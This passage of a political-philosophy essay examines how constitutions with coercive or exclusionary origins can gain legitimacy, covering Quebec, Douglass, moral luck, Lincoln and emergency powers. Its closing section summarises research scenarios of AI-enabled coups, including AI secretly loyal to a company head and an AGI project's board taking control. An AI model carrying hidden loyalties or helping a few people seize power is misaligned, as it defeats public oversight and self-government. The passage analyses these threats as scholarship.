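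A group with a good complaint may also ignore the same complaint from others. In 2025 Quebec's previous government introduced Bill 1, a constitution for the province. The Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador objected in *THE AFNQL DENOUNCES THE COLONIAL NATURE OF BILL 1* (2026) that the bill assumed a single constituent people and that the minister had not consulted First Nations governments. The bill lapsed in June 2026. The Ligue des droits et libertés, which had also called for an open and inclusive process, expressed relief in *Le PL1 aux oubliettes* (2026).

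Politicians benefit from these grievances, and Chile's parties changed what they said about the 2005 reforms whenever it suited them. But the grievances are useful to politicians only if voters already care about them. Even Quebec's federalist governments, which had little to gain from a quarrel with Ottawa, have declined to endorse the 1982 settlement. Opportunism probably explains when these grievances become prominent better than why they exist.

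These explanations are tentative. The three cases are included because the stigma lasted, so they can't show how often it fades, and two of them began with coups only seven years apart. Most of the evidence is speeches and votes on other questions, and few of those votes measured what people thought of the constitution's origin.

### What would count as losing it

If a constitution lost the stigma of its founding, people would no longer use its origin as a reason to disobey or replace it. Politicians would argue about its articles on their merits, and attacking its origin would win them few votes. If a particular body had refused to accept the constitution, its later free agreement would be the clearest sign that the stigma had gone. Historians could still condemn Pinochet's plebiscite, just as French historians still argue about May 1958.

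Chile's constitution is the closest to losing its stigma. The left's defence of it against Kast currently serves the left's own interests, so a better test will come when the constitution obstructs a left-wing president. Turkey's constitution plainly keeps its stigma as long as the president calls it a source of shame, although his opponents' reluctance to replace it suggests that some of them trust it more than anything he might write.

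Quebec's legislature could endorse the 1982 settlement, as Meech Lake was meant to make possible. St-Pierre Plamondon has instead promised an independence referendum after Donald Trump leaves office in 2029. If Quebecers vote No, they will remain under the 1982 settlement, still without having been asked whether they accept it.

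## Repairing an exclusionary founding by later inclusion

Quebec's legislature was able to refuse the constitutional settlement of 1982, but enslaved Americans had no chance to refuse the constitution that the states ratified in 1788, which protected slaveholders' power over them. Their descendants can vote and hold office under that constitution, and many defend it as their own. If exclusion was the founding's worst defect, later inclusion seems like the natural way to repair it.

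But inclusion came slowly, and the legal dates make it look quicker than it was.

| Group | Change in law | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | By the early 1900s Southern states kept most of them from voting, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 |
| Women | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | Most Black women in the South also had to wait until 1965 |
| Native Americans | Citizenship for all by statute, 1924 | Arizona and New Mexico refused many of them the vote until 1948 |

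These changes gave people a say in who governs under the Constitution. Nobody asked them whether they accepted the Constitution itself.

### Garrison and Douglass

William Lloyd Garrison, a white editor who founded the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator* in Boston in 1831, thought no decent person could accept the Constitution. In *On the Constitution and the Union* (1832), he called the compact between free and slave states "null and void from the beginning". He argued that no group of people ever had the right to guarantee slavery, so the framers could not bind themselves to it, let alone their descendants. In company law terms, he thought the compact was void rather than voidable, so no later vote could ratify it. He came to reject voting under the Constitution and wanted the free states to leave the Union.

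Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, began as Garrison's disciple and saw the Constitution as proslavery. His editors on FromThePage think he had abandoned that view by early 1849. But on January 21, 1851, he wrote to Gerrit Smith, an abolitionist who considered the Constitution an antislavery document, that he could not yet agree. He announced his conversion that May in The North Star's *Change of Opinion Announced*. He now believed that the established rules of legal interpretation allowed the text to be made consistent with its preamble, and that abolitionists should demand that it "be wielded in behalf of emancipation". Garrison responded to the announcement by exclaiming that there was "roguery somewhere".

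Garrison and Douglass disagreed mainly about where to look for the Constitution's meaning. Garrison looked to what the framers intended and what the government did. In 1853 he argued that Americans could not have misunderstood for more than sixty years what it was meant to do about slavery, according to The Liberator Files' *Garrison, on controversy regarding Constitution*. In an 1860 speech in Glasgow, Douglass set aside the government's record and the courts' rulings. He asked whether the text guaranteed anyone a right to own another person, according to Teaching American History's *The Constitution of the United States*.

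The US Constitution of 1787 never uses the word "slave". Frederick Douglass read the three-fifths clause as a penalty on slave states, since they would have gained House seats by freeing people. He said the fugitive clause covered people who owed labour under a contract, which a slave could not make. In *The Constitution of the United States*, he described his position as "one of reform, not of revolution".

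Garrison was right about the history. The Southern delegates had accepted broad federal power over commerce, which New England wanted, in return for continuing the slave trade. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who ruled in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens, also thought the framers had left them out of "the people". But Douglass's argument didn't depend on what the framers intended. He was asking what Congress and the courts could do with the Constitution's words, and people can use a text for purposes its drafters would have hated.

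This is a sensible way to use a constitution, but it doesn't ratify one, because Douglass never had to concede that the founders had any authority over him. He could also speak only for himself, not for the almost four million people enslaved in 1860.

A sceptic in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2017) asks whether we can take Douglass's change of opinion seriously, since Congress had just passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. The Act showed that careful interpretation would not free anyone while slaveholders had the votes. Douglass argued that antislavery men should win power and govern instead. They won the presidency in 1860, and eleven Southern states seceded. Abolition then came through a war and a constitutional amendment. So the Constitution did allow abolition, as Douglass had said, but reform alone was not enough to achieve it.

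Garrison had called the Constitution a covenant with death and an agreement with hell, but he supported the Union in the Civil War. He joked in 1862 that he had never expected to see death and hell secede. Even someone who thought the founding void could support the political order once it was breaking with slavery.

### Credit for the repair and blame for the damage

In *The Constitution's Bicentennial*, Thurgood Marshall (1987), the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, called the framers' government "defective from the start". It needed amendments, a civil war and great social change, he said, before it respected the rights that Americans now take for granted. He credited the end of slavery to "those who refused to acquiesce" in outdated ideas of liberty and equality.

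Marshall's account is hard to reconcile with the view, which Burke held about England's constitution, that long acquiescence makes a constitution legitimate. Marshall argued that the American order became worth defending because some people refused to acquiesce.

William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, replied seventeen days later. Reynolds (1987) conceded that the original document had flaws but thought it deserved celebrating. The framers do deserve some credit for providing for amendments, which later reformers used, but they also prevented any amendment from ending the slave trade before 1808. Christopher Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, argues that all three provisions they put, at least in practice, beyond the reach of amendment helped maintain slaveholders' power. One of these was the states' equal votes in the Senate, though that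 also protected small free states.

Another common defence is that the framers were men of their time. Marshall answers by citing Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who told the convention that slave trading defied "the most sacred laws of humanity". Morris then accepted the three-fifths clause and wrote the Constitution's final draft, so he almost certainly understood what he was agreeing to. The better excuse is that without the bargain South Carolina and Georgia would have stayed out of the union and kept their slaves anyway. That may be true, but it would justify the bargain only if the enslaved gained something from it, and they plainly gained less than the people who made it.

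Repairing a political order therefore doesn't excuse the people who founded it. Private law sometimes also separates repairing a wrong from excusing whoever committed it. A repaired order may also fail to compensate the people it wronged. When Congress freed about 3,000 people in Washington in April 1862, it paid their owners up to $300 for each person. It offered the freed people money only if they left the country.

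### Balkin's constitutional faith

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, has a theory that suits Douglass much better than Garrison. In *Constitutional Redemption* (2011), he argues that every actual constitution compromises with evil. People can still commit themselves to one if they believe that they and their successors will fulfil its promises, and if they can help to do so, for example by persuading others to read it differently. So the Constitution's legitimacy today depends partly on what later generations do with it.

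Balkin calls this faith and accepts that it may be mistaken. The country may get worse, and loyalty to the Constitution would then have helped keep an unjust system going.

He is right to admit the risk, but the harm may fall on other people. Someone who died in slavery in 1840 gained nothing from the Voting Rights Act, and it would be odd to tell her that the act made her enslavement part of a legitimate project. The faith also has no deadline, so a believer can always say that redemption is still to come. It would be more persuasive if believers said in advance what would make them give it up, much as Pierre Mendès France set conditions for de Gaulle in 1958.

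### Thresholds, ideals and learning

Garrison treated legitimacy as a test that a constitution passes or fails at the start. Zurn calls this a threshold conception and thinks it came into political theory from law, where a rule is either valid or not. On this view, an exclusionary founding cannot be repaired. If the ratification of 1788 was illegitimate, so are the procedures it set up and any amendment adopted through them, including one that ends the exclusion.

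Zurn prefers to treat legitimacy as a regulative ideal, a standard that a constitution can approach without ever fully meeting. On this view, the Constitution was more legitimate in 1870 than in 1860, and its legitimacy does not require a first act that was both lawful and democratic. The infinite regress of procedures is also no longer a problem, because it arose only from the demand for such an act.

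This fits the history better, but some decisions don't come in degrees. A marshal in 1851 either returned a fugitive slave to Georgia or let her go, and the Constitution's moderate legitimacy overall was no help to her. It had a much stronger claim to the obedience of a Boston merchant, who could vote, and probably had no claim to hers. So the ideal needs at least one threshold, that an order has no right to the obedience of people it enslaves.

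In "Constitutional Democracy" (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes a founding as the start of a project that later generations continue. Each generation works with the same system of rights and corrects how its predecessors applied it. When a country includes a group it had shut out, people fight over the change at first. Later, even the side that opposed it comes to see it as an achievement by standards the founders themselves professed. Habermas accepts that there can be setbacks but thinks that in the long run people must be able to understand this history as a self-correcting learning process.

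Bonnie Honig, an American political theorist, replied the same year in "Dead Rights, Live Futures" that Habermas assumes the direction of progress. His account makes each victory look as if the founding already contained it. The people who fought for those victories could not have known that. They might have lost, and they may have wanted something the founders never promised.

Louisiana illustrates her point. The number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. Supporters of such tests presented them as a reform that would clean up elections, and a white Louisianan in 1910 could have said that the state had learned from the mistakes of Reconstruction. We call the change a regression because supporters of the tests eventually lost the argument.

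Habermas can partly answer Honig's objection, because the two stories are not equally good. Bringing in new voters lets more people judge whether the change was an improvement, whereas Louisiana took the vote from the people most likely to object and then treated the lack of objection as agreement. This is a good reason to count inclusion as progress whoever wins. Honig's objection still holds for questions on which everyone can already vote, because this reason doesn't tell us what would count as progress on them.

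### The power to remake the constitution

The legal theorist Joel Colón-Ríos argues in *The Legitimacy of the Juridical* that a constitution's democratic legitimacy depends on its being open to democratic re-constitution, meaning that citizens must have some way to create a new constitutional order. He distinguishes this from ordinary amendment, which has limits. He is less concerned with whether a constitution is improving than with who can change it.

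Nyberg applies the test to the United States. A constitution can pass in two ways:

- Its founding was democratic, and citizens can still remake it.
- Its founding was not democratic, but citizens can remake it now.

Nyberg's test is whether citizens can remake the constitution today, so the founding makes no difference to the result. This is odd, since he spends many pages on the faults of 1787. A constitution written by an elected and fully inclusive assembly would fail his test if citizens had no way to replace it, and one written by a general would pass if they did.

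Nyberg thinks the American Constitution fails because Article V gives citizens no way to start or approve a change themselves. Thirteen states can block any amendment, and the thirteen smallest had only 4.4% of the population of the fifty states in 2020. He doesn't think the great amendments show that the system works, because Southern states ratified the Fourteenth under pressure and Congress proposed the direct election of senators only when it feared that the states would force a convention. He prefers a procedure in which 15% to 20% of voters can petition for a constituent assembly. A referendum would then decide whether to hold it, and another would approve or reject its text.

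He also doesn't think wide acceptance can cure an exclusionary founding. But he doesn't tell Americans to disobey, because stability and the rule of law are reasons to work within a constitution whether or not it is legitimate.

People who never had a say in a constitution should be able to do more than vote under it, as the test requires. But a constitution that is easy to replace can also endanger them. Between 1890 and 1902, Mississippi, South Carolina, Louisiana, Alabama and Virginia adopted new state constitutions, largely to stop Black citizens from voting. Nyberg's examples of good practice include Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro used the rules on constituent assemblies in 2017 to get around an elected legislature.

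Nyberg can answer the example of the Southern conventions, because he requires a people remaking its constitution to include everyone the new order will bind. This condition makes the test much better. It also means that inclusion must come before the power to remake the constitution, and must be secure enough that a new assembly can't take it away.

### Ferrara and the founders' privilege

The Italian philosopher Alessandro Ferrara would give living citizens much less power. In *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), he argues that a people consists of its past, present and future generations, who write its constitution together. Because present voters are only part of that people, they may not change the constitution's basic design, though they may amend it, even in important ways. An amendment becomes the will of the whole people when later generations accept it, explicitly or tacitly.

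Ferrara wants to prevent any generation from damaging the freedom of the next or undoing what the last one built. But Gianfranco Pellegrino (2025), in an article also called *Sovereignty Across Generations*, objects that Ferrara's theory privileges founders. Under it, founders decide what kind of people they are without an earlier constitution to restrict them, and everyone after them has to stay within that decision. Later citizens who attempt something as ambitious can't know whether they acted legitimately, because their legitimacy depends on people not yet born.

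Pellegrino compares this with Habermas's 1995 complaint about John Rawls that citizens of an already just society could never repeat its founding. Rawls replied that people are fully self-governing if they understand and endorse a just constitution and adjust it as needed. Pellegrino thinks Ferrara cannot use this reply, because Ferrara has already said that later generations are less sovereign. Pellegrino proposes that any generation may start again, provided it leaves the others an equal power to do so.

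Axel Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, argues that the dead should have no authority over present decisions, because those decisions can't significantly affect them. He accepts that constant constitutional change would have significant drawbacks, and that this may be a good reason to follow inherited amendment rules. But he doesn't think a generation that breaks these rules acts illegitimately towards the dead.

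An exclusionary founding raises a further problem for Ferrara, who finds the will of past generations in their constitutional documents. The enslaved people of 1788 belonged to a past generation as much as James Madison did, but nobody let them contribute to those documents. A court that tries to speak for the whole people across time will therefore mostly represent those who could vote. Ferrara can answer that founders must also offer terms that free and equal people could reasonably accept. The founders of 1787 plainly did not, which suggests that Americans should look elsewhere for their founding.

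### Reconstruction as a new founding

Kermit Roosevelt, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks they should. In *The Nation That Never Was* (2022), he rejects the familiar story in which the founders declared that all men are equal and later Americans slowly lived up to it. In his reading, the Declaration of Independence was about when a people may throw off its government, and did not promise equality to outsiders such as the enslaved. He traces the equality that Americans now value to Abraham Lincoln's speech at Gettysburg and the Reconstruction amendments, so he sees today's Americans as heirs of the people who defeated the founders' order. Marshall had made a similar point in 1987, that the Union survived the Civil War but the Constitution did not.

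Treating Reconstruction as a second founding gives Black Americans a founding in which many of them took part, as soldiers, voters and convention delegates, and removes any need to excuse the men of 1787. But Reconstruction had some of the same defects. Its central amendment depended on ratifications made under pressure, and women still could not vote. Nyberg reports that Sanford Levinson, a constitutional scholar at Texas, considers the amendments less transformative than people often claim and points out that many women opposed the Fifteenth for leaving them out. If exclusion disqualifies the first founding, it also counts against the second, though much less heavily, since the second brought in far more people than it turned away.

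The new founding also left much of the old one in place, including the Senate, the Electoral College and Article V. Nyberg calculates that a resident of Wyoming has 68 times as much voting power in the Senate as a resident of California.

Aziz Rana, a law professor at Boston College, argues in *The Constitutional Bind* (2024) that the story of redemption helps protect these arrangements. Americans did not always revere their Constitution, and in the early twentieth century socialists and many other reformers attacked it as undemocratic. Reverence spread as the United States became a world power and presented its Constitution as proof of its commitment to freedom and equality. Reformers who used that language could win real gains for excluded groups, but Americans learned from it to blame injustice on betrayals of the Constitution rather than on the Constitution itself.

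His criticism applies more to Balkin than to Marshall, who warned in his speech against a "blind pilgrimage" to the original document. It is hard to tell how much reverence obstructs reform, because Article V would make structural change very difficult even if Americans disliked the Constitution. State constitutions inspire little reverence and change far more often, but they are also much easier to amend.

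## Founders judged by results they could not foresee

When the delegates in Philadelphia broke Article XIII, they could not have foreseen a lasting republic, great wealth or, eventually, the vote for nearly all adult citizens. Yet people who revere the American Constitution often cite these results to answer complaints about its founding. Philosophers discuss cases like the delegates' as moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge people morally even though much of what we are judging depended on factors beyond their control.

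### Gauguin and the American revolutionaries

The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, expecting it to sound like a contradiction. His main example is a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with pressing claims on him to paint in Tahiti. The painter cares about how this will affect them, and he can't know beforehand whether he has the talent to produce great work. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice, and that no rule could have justified it when the painter left. He couldn't have relied on a rule that excused great artists, because he didn't yet know if he was one, and a rule that excused anyone convinced of his own greatness would reward self-delusion.

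Failure doesn't always show that Gauguin was wrong to leave for Tahiti. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, he will never find out whether his choice was a mistake. If he reaches Tahiti and turns out to be a bad painter, it was a mistake. Founders can fail in both ways. The Roman Republic of 1849 proclaimed its constitution as French troops were entering the city, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. A constitution that lets its first president jail his rivals fails through its own faults.

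Williams thinks success justifies the choice to Gauguin himself, because he now looks back from a life that his painting has made worthwhile. But it doesn't entitle him to have his family accept the justification, and Williams is willing to concede that the justification may not be a moral one. Similarly, Williams says we may approve of what a politician achieved, and even of his decision to do it, but the people he cheated or injured can properly refuse to accept his reasons. Williams thinks it is patronizing to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. So the newspaper editor whom a new court jailed before the vote still has a valid complaint, however well the constitution turns out.

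Founders also gamble mostly with other people's lives. In the same paper, Williams mentions a trustee who takes risks with children's money. The trustee isn't entitled to do this even if the children would get all the profits, and making a profit doesn't remove the objection.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the same symposium and applied the idea to revolutions. He writes in *Moral Luck* that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and worse repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots. The Decembrists, officers who led Russian troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won, but they lost and so bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the soldiers who had followed them.

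Nagel thinks some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them right. He also points out that a revolutionary can predict on the first day how he will be judged in either case. If the revolution fails, he will be responsible for a lot of pointless suffering, and if it succeeds, the outcome will justify him.

This accurately describes how people judge, but Nagel finds it troubling. Suppose two people drive equally recklessly and a child runs in front of one of them. We blame that driver far more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. Nagel thinks we can't easily give up either such judgments or the principle that people are to blame only for what they control, and he has no satisfactory way to reconcile the two. Because he regards the influence of luck as a problem, his argument gives limited help to a founder who wants his success to count in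 his favour.

### The decision, the blame and the result

It helps to judge separately whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, whether the founder is to blame, and whether people should keep the result.

Suppose a commission asked to redraft an electoral law proclaims a constitution in March because it has seen credible documents about a coup planned for April. The decision is reasonable given what the commission knows in March, even if the documents later turn out to be forgeries. Without such documents, the decision would be reckless, even if the police happened to uncover a real plot in May and the proclamation might have saved the country.

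Blame depends partly on whether the founder's decision was reasonable and partly on his honesty and motives. A founder who forged the documents himself deserves blame even if the country flourishes for two centuries. Nagel may be right that blame also depends on the harm.

Whether to keep the constitution depends on how well it works and what would replace it, and hardly at all on the founders' reasons. Madison argues in *Federalist* 40 that people should take good advice whoever offers it, but his argument bears only on this question.

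A good result is also weak evidence of a good decision. Suppose half of all founders are careful and succeed half the time, while the other half are reckless and succeed a quarter of the time. One success then raises the probability that a founder was careful from 1/2 to 2/3. A historian who has the founders' letters can judge their care much more reliably.

Judging founders by results also makes the verdict depend on when we judge. In 1850 the Philadelphia delegates had an impressive record, at least for white Americans. By 1865 their constitution had failed to prevent a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. A century later the record looked good again. The last delegate had died in 1836, so nothing they did could account for these changes.

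### Being glad that it happened

Most people who now praise a successful founding grew up under the order it created. Their gladness is sincere and often reasonable, but it is poor evidence that the founders were right.

Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, argues in "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009) that expecting to be glad of a decision doesn't always show that it is right. The reasoning often works, as when someone who dreads the dentist correctly tells himself that he will be glad he went. But suppose a teenager wants a baby now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. If she has the baby, she will love him and be glad that she didn't wait. Harman thinks her gladness would be reasonable even if her decision was wrong, because it comes from her love for a child who would not otherwise exist.

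She makes a similar point about parents who could cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, they may later be glad they didn't, because they will love the person he has become, and his deafness will be part of who he is. That doesn't show that they were right to leave him deaf. This case is closer to a constitution's effect on its citizens' values, since the same child would have grown up either way, but with a different life and attachments.

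R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, develops the idea in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that people who affirm their own lives are committed to affirming whatever those lives required, which can include terrible injustices. So they may be unable to regret, all things considered, something that was plainly wrong. Wallace finds this disturbing and doesn't think it excuses the wrong. He also disagrees with Williams about Gauguin. A successful Gauguin may be unable to regret leaving his family, but that doesn't justify his decision, and their complaint against him is still valid.

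Many Black Americans exist only because slave traders brought their ancestors to the same place. They can be glad to be alive without thinking the slave trade any less wrong. An American can likewise be glad of her country without concluding that the delegates were entitled to ignore Rhode Island.

People's gladness about a founding is weak evidence that it was right if they would have been just as glad of the opposite result. The descendants of loyalists who fled to Canada after the American Revolution can be as attached to their country as the descendants of the rebels are to theirs, so neither group's gladness tells us much about whether the Revolution was right. Values that an order has taught are even weaker evidence, and Williams himself distrusted acceptance produced by the power being accepted. Immigrants who arrive as adults are somewhat better witnesses because they formed their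 values elsewhere, but even their evidence is mainly about whether the order is worth keeping.

### Ten attempts on the same evidence

Suppose commissions in ten similar countries exceed their mandates on the same evidence. The old orders are bad but tolerable, and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success. Two commissions produce stable democracies and eight bring civil war or tyranny. If a success is worth 10 to a country and a failure is worth -10, the average result is a loss of 6, so the gamble was bad in all ten countries.

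| | Was the decision reasonable? | Are the founders to blame? | Should people keep the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successes | No | Yes, for the risk | Probably |
| The eight failures | No | Yes, for the risk and perhaps also for the harm | No |

A century later, the two democracies have universities, open archives and national holidays honouring their founders. In the other eight countries, war has destroyed many of the records and censors have kept historians away from the rest. If each democracy produces fifty histories of its founding and each failed country produces five, then 100 of the 140 histories describe a success. A reader who took them as a fair sample would put the chance of success at about 71%, when it was actually 20%. A citizen who read only her own country's histories might think success had been almost certain.

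The histories would probably also credit the founders' courage and foresight. They could be right, but the founders in the other eight countries were brave and intelligent too. To find out how good the gamble was, we have to count the failed attempts as well as the constitutions that survived. That is difficult because failures are easy to forget. Most educated people have heard of the Philadelphia Convention, but far fewer know of the Roman Republic of 1849.

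### Jefferson on breaking the law at one's own risk

If founders can't rely on results to vindicate them, they can at least act openly and let others judge them. Thomas Jefferson defended this approach in 1810 after John B. Colvin, a State Department clerk, asked him whether officials must sometimes assume powers the law doesn't give them. Jefferson answered in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* that they must, because saving the country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws. But he added that an officer who does this acts "at his own peril" and must trust his country to judge him justly.

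Colvin was helping General James Wilkinson with his memoirs. In 1806 Wilkinson had arrested men in New Orleans whom he suspected of joining a conspiracy led by Aaron Burr, the former vice-president. He sent them to Washington, although they had a legal right to trial in the territory. He expected Burr's men to come down the Mississippi and a British fleet to arrive by sea. There was no fleet, and Burr's band had collapsed before it reached the river. Jefferson insisted that anyone judging Wilkinson had to consider what he knew at the time, not what people in Washington knew.

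This standard protects an official who fails for reasons he couldn't have foreseen. It should also deny him credit for good luck, although Jefferson doesn't say so. His first example tests the standard well, perhaps by accident. At Germantown in 1777, George Washington fired his cannon at a private house that the British were using as a fortress. The British held the house and Washington lost the battle, but Jefferson still thought he was justified in firing.

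Jefferson also set limits. The excuse doesn't cover officials with petty duties, or cases where there is time to act legally. He imagined that in 1805, three weeks before Congress was due to meet, the president had a chance to buy Florida cheaply but no authority to spend the money. The likelihood of approval so soon was a strong reason to wait. But if the president foresaw that an opponent would delay Congress until the chance had gone, he should buy Florida and trust the country to forgive him. By this standard, the Philadelphia delegates would have to show that it was hopeless to ask the states to amend Article XIII first. The fate of the impost was quite good evidence of that.

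In his introduction to *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, the political scientist Jeremy Bailey points out that Jefferson never claims the Constitution gives officials this power. In Jefferson's view, the officer has broken the law and has to admit it. That is more candid than Madison's attempt to interpret the mandate as allowing the breach.

But Jefferson was hardly a neutral judge. As president, he had supported Wilkinson. He had also bought military supplies without an appropriation after a British ship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* in 1807, and Congress approved the purchases afterwards. Wilkinson had also been taking money from Spain for years. A court-martial acquitted him in 1811, and historians proved the payments from Spanish archives long after his death. Judges can't apply Jefferson's standard well if the officer hides what he knew and whom he was working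 for.

### Lincoln's request to Congress

Abraham Lincoln made an appeal of this kind early in the Civil War. Congress was out of session when the war began in April 1861. Lincoln called out the militia, blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In his *Message to Congress in Special Session* of 4 July, he said he had taken some of these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because of popular demand and public necessity, and trusted that Congress would ratify them.

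Lincoln had also suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention, along the railway between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could do this, but Lincoln didn't comply. In his message he asked whether he should let all the other laws fail to keep this one. He then denied having broken any law, so on this point he was defending himself more than submitting to judgment.

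On 6 August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers, and declared them as valid as if it had authorized them in advance. Its wording almost exactly matched the private-law doctrine of relation back. But Congress did not mention his suspension of habeas corpus. The Senate had debated a resolution that would have approved the suspension too, but never passed it. Congress did not authorize suspension until March 1863.

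That month the Supreme Court decided the *Prize Cases*, which concerned ships that the navy had seized under the blockade before Congress met. The Court held, five to four, that Lincoln had the power to impose the blockade. Justice Robert Grier added that, if Lincoln had lacked that power, Congress had cured the defect, and he quoted the Latin maxim that ratification applies retroactively and is equivalent to a command. The dissenters replied that no later approval could validate a seizure that was illegal when it happened. They had a strong point, since Congress was giving up the shipowners' rights, not its own.

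Congress could have punished Lincoln by impeaching him or refusing him money. But his party controlled it, most Southern members had left, and a Confederate army was within thirty miles of Washington. If Congress had rejected the military measures, it would have had to send home the soldiers who were defending it. Lincoln had not caused that danger by exceeding his powers, so it counts less against the approval than a threat of his own would have. Congress also left habeas corpus out of the approval, which suggests that members were not simply approving whatever he put in front of them.

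Voters had a clearer chance to punish Lincoln in 1864, when he held the presidential election in the middle of the war. His opponents could campaign on his administration's arrests and his suspension of habeas corpus. That summer he privately expected to lose the election, and he was prepared to hand over power, but he won.

### Gross's extra-legal measures

Oren Gross, a law professor, turned this approach into a general theory of emergencies. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argues that it is not always adequate either to apply ordinary law unchanged in a crisis or to write exceptions into it, as different lawyers propose. He also worries that people get used to exceptional powers, which then outlast the emergency. Under his extra-legal measures model, officials may break the law if they believe this is necessary to protect the public from a calamity, but they must openly admit it. The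 public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the officials to account.

The uncertainty is deliberate, because an official who doesn't know whether the public will forgive her has a reason to hesitate before breaking the law. The act also remains illegal until somebody approves it, so it doesn't set a precedent for the next official.

Critics object that this weighs one person's rights against the welfare of many and lets the many decide. A frightened majority may forgive the torture of a suspect from an unpopular minority. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, argues instead that law can respond to emergencies, provided that judges, legislators and the executive all take part. A detained person could then challenge her detention before the majority decides whether to forgive her jailer. But judges must be willing to act in a crisis,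 and the executive may ignore them, as Lincoln ignored Taney.

Founders create a harder problem for Gross than emergency officials do. His model assumes the constitution survives the emergency and the official has to answer under it. Founders replace the constitution, and often the judges as well, as the Venezuelan assembly did in 1999. A founder also has little reason to hesitate if he expects his trial to come thirty years later. Turkey's generals gave themselves immunity, and a court did not sentence Kenan Evren until he was in his nineties.

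The hope of forgiveness can therefore invite abuse, especially if people forgive only those who succeed. In the illustration of the ten countries, each attempt leaves the country worse off by 6 on average. But suppose a founder gains 10 personally if he succeeds, and loses only 2 if he fails, because he can flee abroad. With a one-in-five chance of success, he can expect to gain 0.4, so he goes ahead. If an independent court would punish reckless founders even after a success, cutting his gain from 10 to 5, he could expect to lose 0.6. The threat of punishment thus matters most for successful founders, who are also the best placed to escape it.

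Refusing all forgiveness gives rulers who expect prison a strong reason to stay in power. A compromise would be to forgive founders only for what they disclose, and only if judges they did not appoint find that the founders' decision was reasonable at the time. Until the ruling, the founders would also have to leave those judges in office and stay out of power. The Colombian delegates of 1991 met part of this standard by barring themselves from the next election, but they declared their own acts immune from judicial review.

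## Endorsement of an AI-imposed order that cannot be rejected

The founders in the earlier cases all depended on people who could refuse to help them. The Philadelphia delegates needed nine state conventions, Chávez needed voters, and even Pinochet needed soldiers and clerks. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence. A small group could then impose a constitution and, years later, easily win a vote to approve it, even though a No vote would have changed nothing.

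### How a few people could impose an order

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how a small group or even one person might seize a state, including an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, and those systems would build the same loyalty into later ones, until an army unknowingly bought some. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Once in power, such rulers could ignore strikes and dismiss their own allies, because AI could do the work of both strikers and allies.

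Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AI project could gain control of the world without anyone plotting it. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would have to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AI then helped to build much better AI within a short time, the board could become more powerful than any government and in effect govern the world. It might hand power back, but "that would be the project's choice". A much smaller version of this problem already exists. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, points out that a few employees at AI companies write the documents that set how widely used systems behave, and that the public never gave them this authority.

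Both scenarios are conjecture. They require AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, which Forethought said in 2025 was far beyond existing systems. The scenario with an army of obedient machines also requires a government to deploy one. The world-government scenario requires developers who can reliably make AI do what they intend, and progress that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. It also requires everyone else to react too late, because a company's own government could take over the company, and other countries could threaten war or cut off the supply of chips. Forethought considers a rapid burst of AI progress fairly likely, but it labels the 2026 note unfinished and the note's recommendations weakly held.

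Power could also drift to a few people without a coup or a sudden leap in technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. AI systems from large companies help the parties choose their candidates, and voters who no longer have jobs elect whoever offers the best handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most people go along with this because they are getting richer.

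### Why a No might change nothing

Suppose the board of an AI project takes control of a country, proclaims a constitution and governs for ten years. It then holds a referendum on the constitution, and 92% vote Yes. A No vote might have changed nothing for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

One problem is that nobody could remove the board. The No vote in Chile's 1988 plebiscite took effect partly because Pinochet's colleagues would not help him ignore it. On the night of the vote, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the No seemed to have won, and the junta refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. An army of machines loyal to the board would have no commander who might refuse to help it ignore a vote. People could still give their honest opinion in the referendum, but their approval would fail the private-law test that a principal must be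 free to refuse.

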